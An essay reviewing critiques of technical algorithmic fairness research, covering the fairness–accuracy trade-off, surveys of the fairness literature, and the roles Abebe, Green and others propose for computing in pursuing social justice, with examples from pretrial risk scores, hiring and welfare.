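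Cooper and Abrams cite Gieryn and Porter to support the authority claim but do not test it. They interviewed no judges or officials and ran no experiment on readers. Gieryn wrote about how scientists campaigned for public standing, and Porter described engineers who turned to calculation because outsiders distrusted them. This work makes the claim plausible but does not show that a fairness metric makes anyone more willing to accept a decision.

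The claim about conflict is partly right as mathematics. A fairness rule removes some models from consideration. The best of the remaining models cannot be more accurate than the best of them all:

$$\max_{m \in F} A(m) \le \max_{m \in M} A(m)$$

A fairness rule narrows the set of models to choose from, so adding one can never raise the best accuracy achievable on a fixed set of records, though accuracy may stay the same. This result stops being informative when the records are wrong or when someone collects new ones. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* cites several projects in which researchers improved accuracy and fairness together by gathering more data or correcting for bias in the data they had.

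When fairness is a mathematical constraint, it takes priority over accuracy, because a model must satisfy it no matter how much accuracy an exception would gain. The phrase "cost of fairness" suggests the opposite because researchers take the unconstrained model as the starting point and record every departure from it as a loss.

### Equality, context and more data

Cooper and Abrams identify three further assumptions that they consider largely unexamined. They say they cannot be exhaustive and have picked out patterns, so their examples show that the assumptions exist in this literature but not how widespread they are.

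According to the critics, researchers assume that fairness is equality, because a system scores better on most metrics when two numbers match. Their counterexample is affirmative action, which American universities and employers have used to open places to groups they had long excluded. Opponents call it reverse discrimination because it doesn't compare SAT scores point for point. Its premise is that treating people with unequal histories exactly alike can prolong the unfairness.

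The example is a good objection to identical cutoffs but a weaker one to the metrics in these papers, which usually equalise results. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues proved that the best way to equalise results generally requires a different cutoff for each race. For example, a court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. A university that enforced equal admission rates would be doing something very similar to affirmative action. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recalls that his co-author Solon Barocas warned in 2017 that many fairness efforts might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed. Cooper and Abrams are still right that matching numbers is a limited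 form of repair, since equal admission rates this year do nothing for the people the university rejected thirty years ago.

The second assumption critics challenge is that context is irrelevant. Researchers measure accuracy against past records that may contain label bias, so a prediction counted as an error may be correct. If past discrimination shaped the records, a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is partly a trade-off between fairness and past unfairness, which Cooper and Abrams call tautological. Researchers also judge each decision by its immediate effects, although policymakers care about what happens over years. The critics single out Corbett-Davies and colleagues for assuming that policymakers want to maximise "immediate utility".

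As Cooper and Abrams acknowledge, Corbett-Davies and colleagues stated this assumption openly. They chose the word "immediate" to make clear that they were leaving out "long-term, systemic effects". They also discuss errors in the records, and write that heavier policing in minority neighbourhoods may lead to more arrests of Black people than of white people who commit the same crimes, so a model may underestimate the danger that white defendants pose. They argue that the problem is smaller when the outcome is serious crime, citing research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violence matched victims' reports.

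The third assumption concerns the proposal to collect more data on a group when a model makes more mistakes about it. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split the difference in errors between groups by cause. Some errors arise because there are too few records, some because the recorded variables don't separate the people who repay from those who don't, and some because the model is of the wrong kind. More data can help with the first two. In case studies on predicting income, deaths and review ratings, they found that collecting data could often reduce discrimination without sacrificing accuracy.

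Alejandro Noriega-Campero and colleagues, in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), proposed to collect the extra information while the system is in use. Let $b_i$ be the number of facts the system gathers about person $i$. The average over all $n$ people has to stay within a budget:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} b_i < b_{max}$$

If a bank must ask fewer than eight questions per applicant on average, it could ask four of an applicant who is easy to classify and ten of one who is hard to classify, for an average of seven.

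Cooper and Abrams object that gathering data on people is a form of surveillance, and that American authorities have never watched everyone equally. They mention the tracking of Black activists from Martin Luther King to Black Lives Matter, of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and of Muslims after the attacks of 2001. The proposed remedy would collect more data from groups already watched more closely and leave privileged groups alone. Even researchers who account for the burden of each question tend to get this wrong. One team assumed that each question burdens everyone equally, although a question about gender identity can expose a transgender applicant to discrimination and places almost no burden on other applicants.

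This is the most original of their objections, since the harm doesn't appear in any fairness metric and the researchers had not treated it as unfairness. However, knowing too little about people can also wrong them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that redlining worked because lenders judged applicants by their neighbourhood and ignored information that would have shown a particular family was creditworthy. Answering ten questions might have got that family a loan. It matters a great deal whether the applicant can refuse to answer and whether the police can see the file, so the objection would be stronger if it distinguished a bank's request for rent receipts from an intelligence agency's surveillance.

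Cooper and Abrams suggest that researchers treat surveillance as another constraint and ask how much of it is tolerable for a given gain in fairness. This is itself an optimisation problem, but they see it as a way to make a value judgement visible. They also say that it may be time to reconsider the trade-off framing altogether.

### Optimal for what?

The optimum claim depends on what researchers mean when they call something optimal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues are a useful test, because they reformulate fairness as constrained optimisation in so many words and because Cooper and Abrams return to them repeatedly. Their objective function for a rule $d$ that detains some defendants before trial is

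$$u(d,c) = \mathbb{E}[Y\,d(X)] - c\,\mathbb{E}[d(X)]$$

In the simplest case, $d(X)$ is 1 if the rule detains a defendant with characteristics $X$ and 0 if it releases them. $Y$ is 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime when free. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all defendants, so the first term represents crimes prevented and the second represents people detained, with each detention counted as equal in harm to $c$ violent crimes. If $c$ is 0.25, detaining four people is as bad as one violent crime, and the best rule without a fairness constraint detains everyone whose risk is at least 25%. If $c$ is 0.5, the cutoff rises to 50%.

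The paper proves that there is exactly one best rule once someone has set $c$ and chosen one of three fairness criteria or none, provided that risk scores are spread smoothly over the whole range. The best rule is different for every value of $c$ and every criterion, and the proof gives no basis for choosing among these rules.

Using records on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they then estimated how much each criterion would increase violent crime if the court detained 30% of defendants. Equal detention rates for Black and white defendants would lead to 9% more violent crime by released defendants than the rule that maximised safety. Equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime would lead to 7% more, and equal rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions 4% more. The next part of the paper, "The cost of public safety", estimates how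 unequal detention would be under the rule that maximised safety. That rule would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants. Cooper and Abrams credit the paper as a rare exception to the habit of measuring only what is lost by imposing fairness.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter either. They write that "it is ultimately unclear what course of action is best", though they add that American constitutional law strengthens the case for a single cutoff. They stress at the outset that an algorithm does not rule out other policies, such as social services for released defendants or supervision in place of jail. Hardt and colleagues are similarly careful. They show how to adjust a model "optimally" to remove discrimination "according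 to our definition", and they devote part of the paper to what such definitions cannot detect.

In these papers, "optimal" means best for a goal that the researchers state. The critics' claim about optimality therefore misdescribes the papers, though it could still be true of what readers take away, since a judge may hear that a rule is optimal without ever hearing which goal it is optimal for.

The quantities that Corbett-Davies and colleagues hold fixed give the critics some support. They never argue for a value of $c$. For the Broward calculations, they set the detention rate at 30% because COMPAS, a commercial risk score, rated that share of defendants as medium or high risk. How many people to jail matters at least as much as how to divide them by race, and here the number came from existing software. The researchers say this openly, and they mention later that a court could raise the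 cutoff for everyone. But the figures of 9%, 7% and 4% all depend on the 30% rate, and people could easily quote them without mentioning it.

### Certificates of fairness

Some companies drop the conditions. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that parity metrics, which compare results between groups, succeed commercially even though they fail as solutions to injustice.

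Their reason for expecting failure comes from political philosophy. In ideal theory, a philosopher describes a perfectly just world and judges the real world by how far it is from that ideal. The danger is treating every step that shortens the distance as an improvement. If a just society would ignore race, for example, then abolishing affirmative action looks like progress, whatever happens to the people it was helping. Fazelpour and Lipton see the same kind of reasoning, on a small scale, in the use of parity metrics. The ideal is a world in which two groups get equal results, the metric measures the distance from it, and the algorithm reduces that distance regardless of its cause.

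They give several examples of what parity metrics miss. A judge who refuses parole to every prisoner without reading the files treats all groups equally but wrongs nearly everyone. White students are under-represented at American universities compared with Asian students, and Black students compared with white ones. A parity metric treats both gaps alike, although a history of exclusion explains only the second. Their best evidence is an earlier analysis by Lipton and two colleagues of real applications to a graduate programme in computer science. The algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates without seeing anyone's gender, so it favoured applicants whose other characteristics resembled those of women. It gave an advantage to applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalised those in male-dominated ones such as machine learning.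 The overall admission rates matched, but the algorithm penalised women in machine learning, whom the department most needed if it wanted diversity there.

That result counts against one family of methods, and an algorithm with access to gender data would have avoided the problem. But it shows that a system can satisfy its fairness metric by harming some of the people the metric was supposed to help, so a good score is weak evidence of justice.

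Fazelpour and Lipton warn that fairness methods risk serving "as *solutionism* if not as solutions". A company under suspicion can keep using its system, report one metric and claim "a certificate of fairness". They cite Pymetrics, a hiring platform that advertised its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based only on demographic parity. They hold researchers partly responsible, because many papers present a metric as a definition of fairness and then call any algorithm that satisfies it fair.

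An advertisement is better evidence for the authority claim than a research paper, because it shows that a seller outside the field expected the mathematics to persuade. It shows only that expectation, though, and Fazelpour and Lipton don't report whether any employer, regulator or job applicant believed the advertisement.

### A bandage for a bandage

Narayanan helped write the field's main textbook and describes the experience as "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He now thinks the debate about whether algorithms can be fair "misses the mark", because a model's statistical properties have little reliable connection with what happens to people. Like Selbst and colleagues, he calls it a category error, but he also criticizes fairness itself. Journalists found in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones, and a large body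 of research on that gap followed. Even if there had been no gap, he argues, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, based on a score they could hardly challenge, and comparing groups would not reveal that problem.

Narayanan's main example is hiring. Employers don't know how to identify good workers, so they buy software that scores video interviews or simple games. Vendors audit the software for bias but, according to Narayanan, have never let independent auditors test whether it predicts job performance. When journalists tested one product, adding a bookshelf to the background of a video raised the candidate's score. He calls fairness work of this kind "a bandage for a bandage" because the audits cover up the flaws of software that itself covers up a broken hiring process.

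He credits the field with some successes. For example, British police changed a risk tool after concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. He also admires a quantitative study that asked people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime. The answers implied that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing risk score could identify people who posed that risk. In the terms used by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, the study tried to measure $c$, and it led to a more radical conclusion than any fairness metric in their paper. He advises using fairness metrics as diagnostics that may reveal a problem, and never as constraints to satisfy.

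Narayanan also answers the defence that "optimal" only means optimal for a stated goal. The defence assumes that someone can state the goal beforehand. He draws on a 1959 article by Charles Lindblom, who argued that administrators cannot rank values such as freedom and security in the abstract, but find out what they value by choosing between particular policies. If Lindblom was right, a legislator cannot yet answer an engineer who asks for the value of $c$, and the engineer may choose whatever value is technically convenient. A trade-off curve could help, because it gives the legislator particular options to compare, but only if the legislator sees the curve before the engineer has picked a point on it.

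He is more cautious about displacement than his metaphor suggests. He writes that many scholars assert or imply that small improvements hold back deeper reform, but that "this is hard to test empirically". He leaves open whether the push for fairer algorithms makes injustice worse or merely fails to reduce it.

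## Counts of the literature: how technical fairness research is

Cooper and Abrams's examples don't show how common the assumptions they criticise are. Other researchers have sorted hundreds or thousands of papers into categories and counted them. Their counts suggest that most fairness research is technical, though a substantial minority isn't. The proportions depend on where the researchers searched and what they counted as technical.

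### A baseline from machine learning

Fairness research grew out of a field whose best-known papers rarely discussed society. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined the 100 most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and labelled every value, meaning any property that the writers treated as desirable in their work. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons, although the team was looking for ethical values like these. Of the 100 papers, 68% did not mention a societal need, only 4% made a rigorous case that the research met one, and 98% did not mention possible harms.

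These papers are famous, so less prominent ones may differ. Labelling a paper's values also takes judgement, and when two people labelled the same paper, their agreement was only moderate after allowing for chance. But justice never comes up in these papers, and noticing that doesn't take fine judgement.

A newer and much larger count shows how far researchers on AI ethics, a category that includes fairness, have moved from that baseline. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people, using AI ethics research for comparison. They collected 69,344 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, dropped 54 that had no usable abstract, and used a language model to classify the rest based on their titles and abstracts. When a second model disagreed with the first, a human reader sided with the first in 96 of 131 cases.

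Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 78% mentioned harm to people or social groups. That is partly true by definition, because Silva and Oduro defined AI ethics as research on such harms. About 69% of the ethics papers used automated metrics, meaning scores that a computer can calculate. Roughly one in ten papers studied people, and about one in twenty drew on a system in actual use. The ethics papers seem to differ from the famous machine-learning papers more in subject than in method.

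However, only 42% of the ethics papers were mainly about fairness and discrimination, so the proportions for those papers alone may differ. The 69% figure also does not measure solutionism, since a researcher can use a metric either to expose a harmful system or to repair one.

### The main conference and the papers published elsewhere

Many of the critics and the researchers they criticise publish at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) classified by hand 224 papers from its meetings between 2018 and 2021. They labelled 61% as science or engineering and 30% as humanities, social sciences or arts. About a third of the papers used qualitative methods such as interviews, and a tenth were about law.

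The details fit the critics' account better than the totals do. Fairness was a topic of 69% of the papers, and most of those dealt with unequal outcomes between groups. Few dealt with fair procedure, which Selbst and colleagues said the formulas leave out. Work on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards and largely ignored regulation. When Laufer and colleagues had a computer group the papers by vocabulary, one group combined fairness with words such as "optimal" and "cost". The language that Cooper and Abrams object to was therefore common enough to form a theme, though the grouping doesn't show whether the writers explained what purpose their optimum served.

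Laufer and colleagues, one of whom was Cooper of Cooper and Abrams, acknowledge that they began with the conviction that the conference needed a wider range of work. They also found that law, social science and ethics became more prominent there over the four years. Some of the later change is deliberate. The 2025 programme chairs broadened the call for papers in pursuit of an inclusive "big tent" (FAccT, 2025). The conference accepted 206 papers that year, nearly as many as Laufer and colleagues had for all four years, so their 61% may no longer hold. Silva and Oduro's sample includes those newer papers, but their figures on method combine all ten conferences.

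FAccT is also unrepresentative of the wider field. Silva and Oduro found that 66% of ethics papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language processing. The share at FAccT and the two other ethics conferences in their sample fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25. Papers at the general conferences are probably more technical, because the reviewers there are mostly computer scientists. If so, counting only FAccT papers makes fairness research look less technical than it is.

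Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, searched more widely, screening 6,027 papers and keeping 1,570 from computer science and law. They used titles and abstracts to count the papers that dealt with a particular area of life, such as hiring or health. The share rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023. Under their strict rule, a paper that tested a general method on the COMPAS records counted as criminal justice research only if its authors went further, for example by consulting experts or considering the relevant law.

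This is the best numerical support for Cooper and Abrams's complaint that researchers treat context as irrelevant, although the trend weakens their case. Legal scholars were much more likely than computer scientists to focus on a particular area. Lenders and Oloo give examples of what such focused work can find. One study of hiring software found that the result could depend on whether the program read a résumé as plain text or as a PDF, which nobody would discover from a general theorem about error rates.

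### Algorithms, frameworks and planning

Fairness research looks most technical in software engineering, the study of how people design, build and test programs. For *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for computer science papers that mentioned both "software" and "fairness", and found 1,722. They narrowed these to 305 by screening titles and abstracts, then to 87 by applying stricter criteria. They added eight by following citations and sorted the resulting 95 studies by what each contributed.

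| Main contribution | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and algorithms | 29 | 31% |
| Frameworks | 23 | 24% |
| Testing and verification | 13 | 14% |
| Empirical analyses | 12 | 13% |
| Tools | 10 | 11% |
| New metrics | 8 | 8% |

Algorithms and frameworks together make up 55% of the studies, about four times the share of empirical analyses, which examine how existing systems behave. But "framework" here covers any structured approach or set of guidelines, and some frameworks are not technical fixes in the critics' sense. Fifteen of the 95 studies dealt with systems that fail to match real-world requirements. Eight of these studies proposed frameworks, and only one proposed an algorithm.

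When Nepomuceno and Petrillo sorted studies by stage of work, they found 46 on implementation and 38 on testing, but only seven on planning and six on defining the problem. A team can still decide not to build anything during planning, so these figures are what one would expect from the solutionism trap. Similarly, 75 studies were on detecting bias and 56 on reducing it, but only 21 were on explaining it. Sarewitz and Nelson's rule about cause and effect is hard to meet if few researchers study the causes of bias.

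Half of the studies used the same set of American census records on income, and nearly a third used the COMPAS records. Laufer and colleagues also found these two datasets at the top of their list. Reusing data makes methods easier to compare, but it also lets researchers publish on fairness without meeting anyone a system has assessed.

The selection method explains part of this result. People who write about software fairness have usually accepted that software will be used. A paper arguing that courts should release most defendants by default, with no risk score, would probably not have matched the search, and might have failed the selection criteria if it had. The mapping describes how software engineers approach fairness and doesn't measure how much attention other remedies receive elsewhere.

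### Samples made up of critics

The choice of papers can also favour the critics. In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 articles from the humanities and social sciences. All 45 engineering reviews described fairness as results that do not discriminate, and 19 described it as a formal property of the system. Thirty-nine included adjusting the model as a remedy, and five included legal regulation. The most common limitation in the humanities and social science articles, raised in 20 of the 25, was that people who work on AI fairness fail to deal with the complexity of social life. Seven argued that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot be made fair.

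Valença and de Souza Santos give the example of Uber drivers in Rio de Janeiro who were killed after navigation software sent them through areas controlled by militias. No fairness metric would have detected the danger, because the software was not dividing anything between groups.

One criterion for including a humanities article was that it criticised engineers' approaches to fair technology, so the figure of 20 out of 25 does not measure opinion across the humanities. The engineering reviews had no equivalent criterion, which makes their admissions more significant. In these reviews, the challenge engineers mentioned most often was that fairness depends on context, and some wrote that technical methods do not address the causes of discrimination. Engineers evidently know the critics' objection, but the remedies they list are still mostly changes to models and data.

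*Rethinking Fairness*, a survey by Lindsay Weinberg (2022), covers 58 sources from 2015 to 2021 that explicitly presented themselves as critiques of computational fairness. It sorts their objections into nine themes, including solutionism and the use of fairness measures to avoid regulation. The survey is a good guide to what critics object to, but it can't show how many scholars share the objections, because it includes only critiques.

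### From publication to displacement

Laufer and colleagues concluded that the emphasis on machine learning and quantitative fairness was "displacing discussions about broader AI policy and governance". Their figures don't establish that, because a topic can lose share while the work on it grows. If a conference accepts 30 policy papers out of 100 one year and 50 out of 250 the next, the share of policy papers falls from 30% to 20% even though there are 20 more of them. It is also unclear whether the technical researchers would otherwise have worked on policy. Someone who designs fairness algorithms might have turned to faster image recognition rather than housing law.

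*A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (2025) covers 61 papers on equity from fairness conferences and 141 from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Before 2018, each field produced fewer than five such papers a year. Output then rose in both, which suggests that different kinds of work can grow together. The increase doesn't show that technical work displaced equity research, but it doesn't rule that out either, since output in both fields might have grown faster without the technical work. The review also shows that much of the research critics ask for is published outside fairness conferences, so a search of those conferences would miss it.

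Funding would be more direct evidence than papers. Weinberg's survey had funding from a joint programme of the US National Science Foundation and Amazon. Weinberg reads the programme's goal as paying for computational research that would help AI systems gain acceptance. If she is right, the funders expected fairness research to make people more willing to accept AI, broadly in line with the authority claim, although they also paid for her survey of critiques.

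Counting every paper equally also hides differences in influence. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) studied 692 papers on AI bias and found that annual output roughly tripled between 2021 and 2025. General work on fairness and reducing bias was the largest category, with 46% of the papers. The median paper had nine citations, but a few had thousands, which raised the average to 93.5. A typical fairness paper may be technical, but the most cited was Obermeyer and colleagues' investigation of a real health-care algorithm that under-referred Black patients, followed by Bender and colleagues' critique of large language models. Dwork and colleagues' mathematical definition of individual fairness came third.

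Citations also don't show what happens outside universities. Shrestha and colleagues note that such measures do not capture how people negotiate, adopt and contest ideas of fairness. Only 11 of Nepomuceno and Petrillo's 95 studies described technology that was in use or close to it. A tool that no court or bank has adopted can hardly have replaced another remedy there, though the promise of such a tool might have delayed that remedy.

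A historical case in Weinberg's survey supports the displacement claim better than any of these counts. When American civil rights and feminist activists objected to insurers sorting people into risk classes to set prices, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a complex technical matter to avoid regulation. According to research by Rodrigo Ochigame that Weinberg cites, the argument shifted from whether insurers should classify people this way to whether their predictions were accurate.

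## Abebe and colleagues on what computing can do for social change

In the insurance dispute, technical language reduced an argument about justice to one about accuracy. Abebe and colleagues look for ways technical work can broaden an argument instead. They "emphatically reject" the idea that technology can solve injustice on its own, and they acknowledge the criticism that much fairness research treats flawed institutions as fixed. But they also wrote to answer critics who doubt that computing has anything to offer people who want fundamental change. They seek a position between solutionists and these critics, in which computing would "support, rather than supplant" other remedies.

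In a passage on avoiding solutionism, Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) cites Abebe and colleagues for the point that algorithms help most when they accompany wider reforms. Abebe and colleagues do argue this, but they also defend computational research. One of the six authors, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, helped prove that common fairness metrics conflict, and the group thinks such proofs can be politically useful.

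The worry about college admissions described above shows what Abebe and colleagues want to avoid. Suppose a university adjusts its model until applicants from rich and poor neighbourhoods receive offers at the same rate. One office can do that in a single season, whereas improving high schools takes money, teachers and years of political support. The adjustment does nothing for teenagers who never apply to college. It also removes the unequal admission figures, which were a visible sign that some schools were failing. Campaigners for better schools then have to explain why a problem the university reports as solved still needs money.

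Abebe and colleagues offer this as a possibility and give no example of a university where it happened. The opposite could also happen, because newly admitted students who struggled would give the university new evidence of what their schools had not taught them. Whether a fix replaces a deeper reform seems to depend on what people do with the information it produces. Abebe and colleagues propose four roles for computing, which they call diagnostic, formalizer, rebuttal and synecdoche, and these mostly involve producing information.

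### Measuring a problem without claiming to fix it

Researchers use computing as a diagnostic when they measure an injustice without prescribing a remedy. In the best-known example, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three commercial facial analysis programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but did not exceed 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. For the women with the darkest skin, two of the programs had error rates above 46%, according to MIT News, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

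Microsoft and IBM responded by announcing that they had made their programs more accurate across gender and skin colour. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns to get rid of particular algorithms and found that many organisations cited the audit when they suspended the sale or use of facial recognition. The audit was only indirect evidence about that technology, which identifies people rather than guessing their gender. Still, the same figures led some companies to repair a product and helped persuade others to stop selling or using facial recognition, so measuring bias does not have to end in a technical fix.

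Abebe and colleagues concede that a measurement can become a target. For example, some employers strictly enforce the four-fifths guideline on selection rates and neglect other kinds of discrimination. Diagnosing a problem may also change nothing. People already know that homelessness and mass incarceration are widespread, but they lack the will or the agreement to act.

Auditors also need access to the system, which its owners may refuse. In Missouri, legal aid organisations and outside researchers avoided this problem by asking home care nurses to fill out assessments for 1,200 patients. They used these to estimate how a proposed algorithm would change people's care. In Johnson and colleagues' account, the measurement depended as much on the nurses as on anyone who could program.

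### Making a vague rule explicit

Laws often require officials to follow standards as general as the "best interests of the child". The vagueness lets a social worker respond to an unusual family, and it lets legislators pass a law when they can't agree on anything more specific. But each social worker then decides what the phrase requires, usually out of public view. To automate the decision, a programmer has to write the rule down, and Abebe and colleagues argue that this gives the public something definite to object to.

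Their main example is pretrial risk assessment. At a bail hearing, the legally relevant dangers are that the defendant will flee the area or violently harm someone. But some scores predict whether the defendant will miss any appointment connected with the case. People miss appointments because they have no transport or have confused the date, so a score that counts those absences exaggerates how dangerous they are. A judge who privately treats every missed appointment as a sign of danger makes the same mistake, but a defence lawyer would have a much harder time finding it.

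The dispute over what to predict has led some people to propose changing the models and others to question whether courts should use them at all. Some activists who object to the scores are also collecting new kinds of data for courts, such as evidence of a defendant's support in the community. Formalisation therefore seems to have widened the argument, though not on any scale until more than a hundred civil rights organisations joined it.

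Nothing guarantees that the choices will be public. Narayanan describes how algorithms for allocating donated organs came to favour utilitarian goals, such as saving the most years of life, over other moral considerations. This was a large change in medical ethics, and it seems to have happened without much public awareness or debate, even though the goal had been written down.

Abebe and colleagues accept this risk and add that designers tend to leave out values that are hard to quantify and to use whatever data is cheapest. Formal models also direct moral attention to individuals. Abebe and colleagues quote the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1979 that researchers should evaluate "not students or welfare recipients but alternative policies for dealing with their problems". Scoring each defendant evaluates individuals, which Campbell warned against, even if everyone can read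 the formula.

### Showing what a tool cannot do

Computing serves as rebuttal when computer scientists use their expertise to say that a proposed system won't work. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to use software in its "Extreme Vetting" programme to predict whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". A group of computing scholars wrote a letter saying that no computational method could assess such traits reliably or objectively, and the agency later abandoned the plan. The timing suggests that the letter helped, but Abebe and colleagues don't show why the agency changed course. They also credit computer scientists with making politicians less enthusiastic about paperless voting machines and secret access to encrypted messages.

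Mathematical proofs can also show the limits of technical approaches. Common fairness metrics have been proven to conflict when groups have different base rates, so no developer can promise a score that satisfies all of them. This complicates the displacement claim, because researchers established this limit by expressing fairness mathematically.

When critics say that a technology doesn't work, the danger is that people will hear that it doesn't work yet. The sociologist Kevin Haggerty noticed this in arguments about surveillance cameras. Opponents kept pointing out that the cameras did little to prevent crime, which implied that more effective cameras would be acceptable and helped set the specifications for the next version. Haggerty thought the real nightmare might be that the technology would "function perfectly".

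One of the cases in Johnson and colleagues' collection followed this course. Epic rebuilt its widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, after investigators found flaws in it. The new version used different inputs and a different target. For a hospital that was probably the right result, because few people object to predicting sepsis accurately. Police facial recognition is different. Nabil Hassein argued in 2017 that a perfectly accurate system would make police oppression more effective.

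So a rebuttal should state which objection it is making. The scholars who opposed the visa software had a fairly safe argument because they denied that anyone could measure the trait at all. But even that argument depends on what software can do, while an objection to judging immigrants by their predicted contribution would hold no matter how good the software became. Abebe and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake. A social media company can't identify hate speech perfectly, but it may still have a duty to filter what it can.

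### Using software to talk about poverty

A synecdoche is a figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole, as when "wheels" means a car. Abebe and colleagues use the word for criticism of a computer system that draws attention to a much larger injustice. Their example is *Automating Inequality* (2018), in which Virginia Eubanks describes three American systems. Indiana automated decisions about who was eligible for welfare, with disastrous results for some of its poorest residents. Los Angeles ranked homeless people to decide who would get scarce housing. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a model to predict child abuse, and the model subjected poor families to far more scrutiny than others.

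Eubanks's book is mainly about poverty. She calls the new systems "more evolution than revolution" because they continue an old practice of sorting poor people into deserving and undeserving. Abebe and colleagues think the book reached more readers as a book about technology than it would have as a book about poverty policy. That is plausible, though they offer no sales figures or surveys.

Narayanan gives some support to the general idea. He recalls that the belief that algorithms can be biased went from a fringe view to a near-consensus within a few years in the mid-to-late 2010s, partly because bias is easier to measure in a central computer system than across thousands of officials. But he also notes that redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States, so people evidently came to worry about biased software without supporting the remedies for poverty that Eubanks cares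 about.

Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that a focus on software can hide the rest of an injustice and make computing a scapegoat for it. When journalists reported that a Finnish company was paying for prisoners to label data for AI, some commentators replied that prisons had long exploited inmates' labour and only the AI was new. Eubanks herself complains that automated welfare turned questions about what people owe one another into questions of efficiency.

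According to Abebe and colleagues, the Los Angeles mayor's 2016 strategy on homelessness benefited from the ranking system in her example, and policy changes that followed the strategy increased funding for low-income housing and homelessness services. They don't establish how much the ranking contributed. Even so, this is a rare documented case in which a technical system for rationing a scarce good came before an increase in its supply, the reverse of what the displacement claim predicts.

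### Starting from social hierarchy

Green thinks researchers need a different starting point. He calls the usual approach formal algorithmic fairness because it resembles formal equality, the principle of treating like cases alike. This approach examines a single decision and the information that goes into it. Substantive equality, an idea he takes from legal scholars and philosophers, concerns social hierarchies, which rank some groups above others and distribute money, respect and power accordingly.

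To show the limits of the formal approach, Green imagines a pretrial score that is never wrong. It would satisfy both of the metrics that conflict in ordinary scores, since it would mislabel nobody. Green argues that past and present discrimination has left Black Americans with a higher average risk of committing crimes, beyond any bias in arrests. Using the perfect score would therefore send a larger share of Black defendants to jail, punishing people for conditions that discrimination helped to create. Green concedes that the score would help some low-risk Black defendants whom a judge might stereotype, but the racial hierarchy would remain.

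This is a serious argument against treating a fairness metric as the goal. If even the best possible score leaves the injustice in place, closing a gap in error rates can't be enough to remove it. The argument doesn't show that a better score would be worse than the judges who use it.

Green also criticises the view that algorithms promote justice by making trade-offs explicit. The works he cites for that view include some by Barocas and Kleinberg, two of Abebe's co-authors, and the view is close to what Abebe and colleagues say about formalisation. He objects that a precise trade-off between detaining and releasing people can make those seem the only options.

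Ben Green proposes that reformers begin by asking whether the inequality in the data reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, he accepts the usual fairness methods. Otherwise he recommends two kinds of reform. A relational reform reduces the inequality before the decision, and a structural reform reduces the harm to people who are judged unfavourably. In college admissions, a relational reform would share educational resources more equally, and a structural one would create more ways to live comfortably without a degree. He would have reformers ask whether an algorithm could help only after they have chosen reforms.

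### Two approaches to one jail

Suppose a county asks a computer scientist for a fair pretrial risk score. Following Abebe and colleagues, she could measure which people the existing score flags, point out that it treats a missed appointment as a danger, explain which guarantees no score can give, and use the resulting publicity to draw attention to bail. Any of these steps might persuade the county to drop the score. But the four roles have no set order and include no rule for when to stop working on the model.

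If she follows Green, she begins with the people in the jail. Detention takes away their freedom, makes conviction more likely and makes it harder to find work afterwards, adding to any disadvantage they already had. She would then look at reforms. Better access to education, welfare and affordable housing can reduce crime, though slowly. The county could also stop detaining people accused of misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, as several places have done without observing any increase in reoffending. Or it could respond to high risk with practical support.

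Software might still help. Several states use algorithms to clear old criminal records faster, and a model could identify defendants who would benefit from support. If the county insisted on a risk score, Green would want an experiment on how judges respond to it before the court adopted it. Risk scores have not produced the expected increase in releases, largely because judges reacted to them in punitive and racially biased ways.

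Green's order of questions protects better against the solutionism trap because it raises default release before anyone has spent a year on a model. It also requires more agreement, and he admits that supporters of the formal approach tend to answer no to his first questions, even about pretrial detention. A county that rejects his account of racial hierarchy could still accept that missing a bus isn't violence, so an objection to how the score is defined may persuade it when his diagnosis doesn't.

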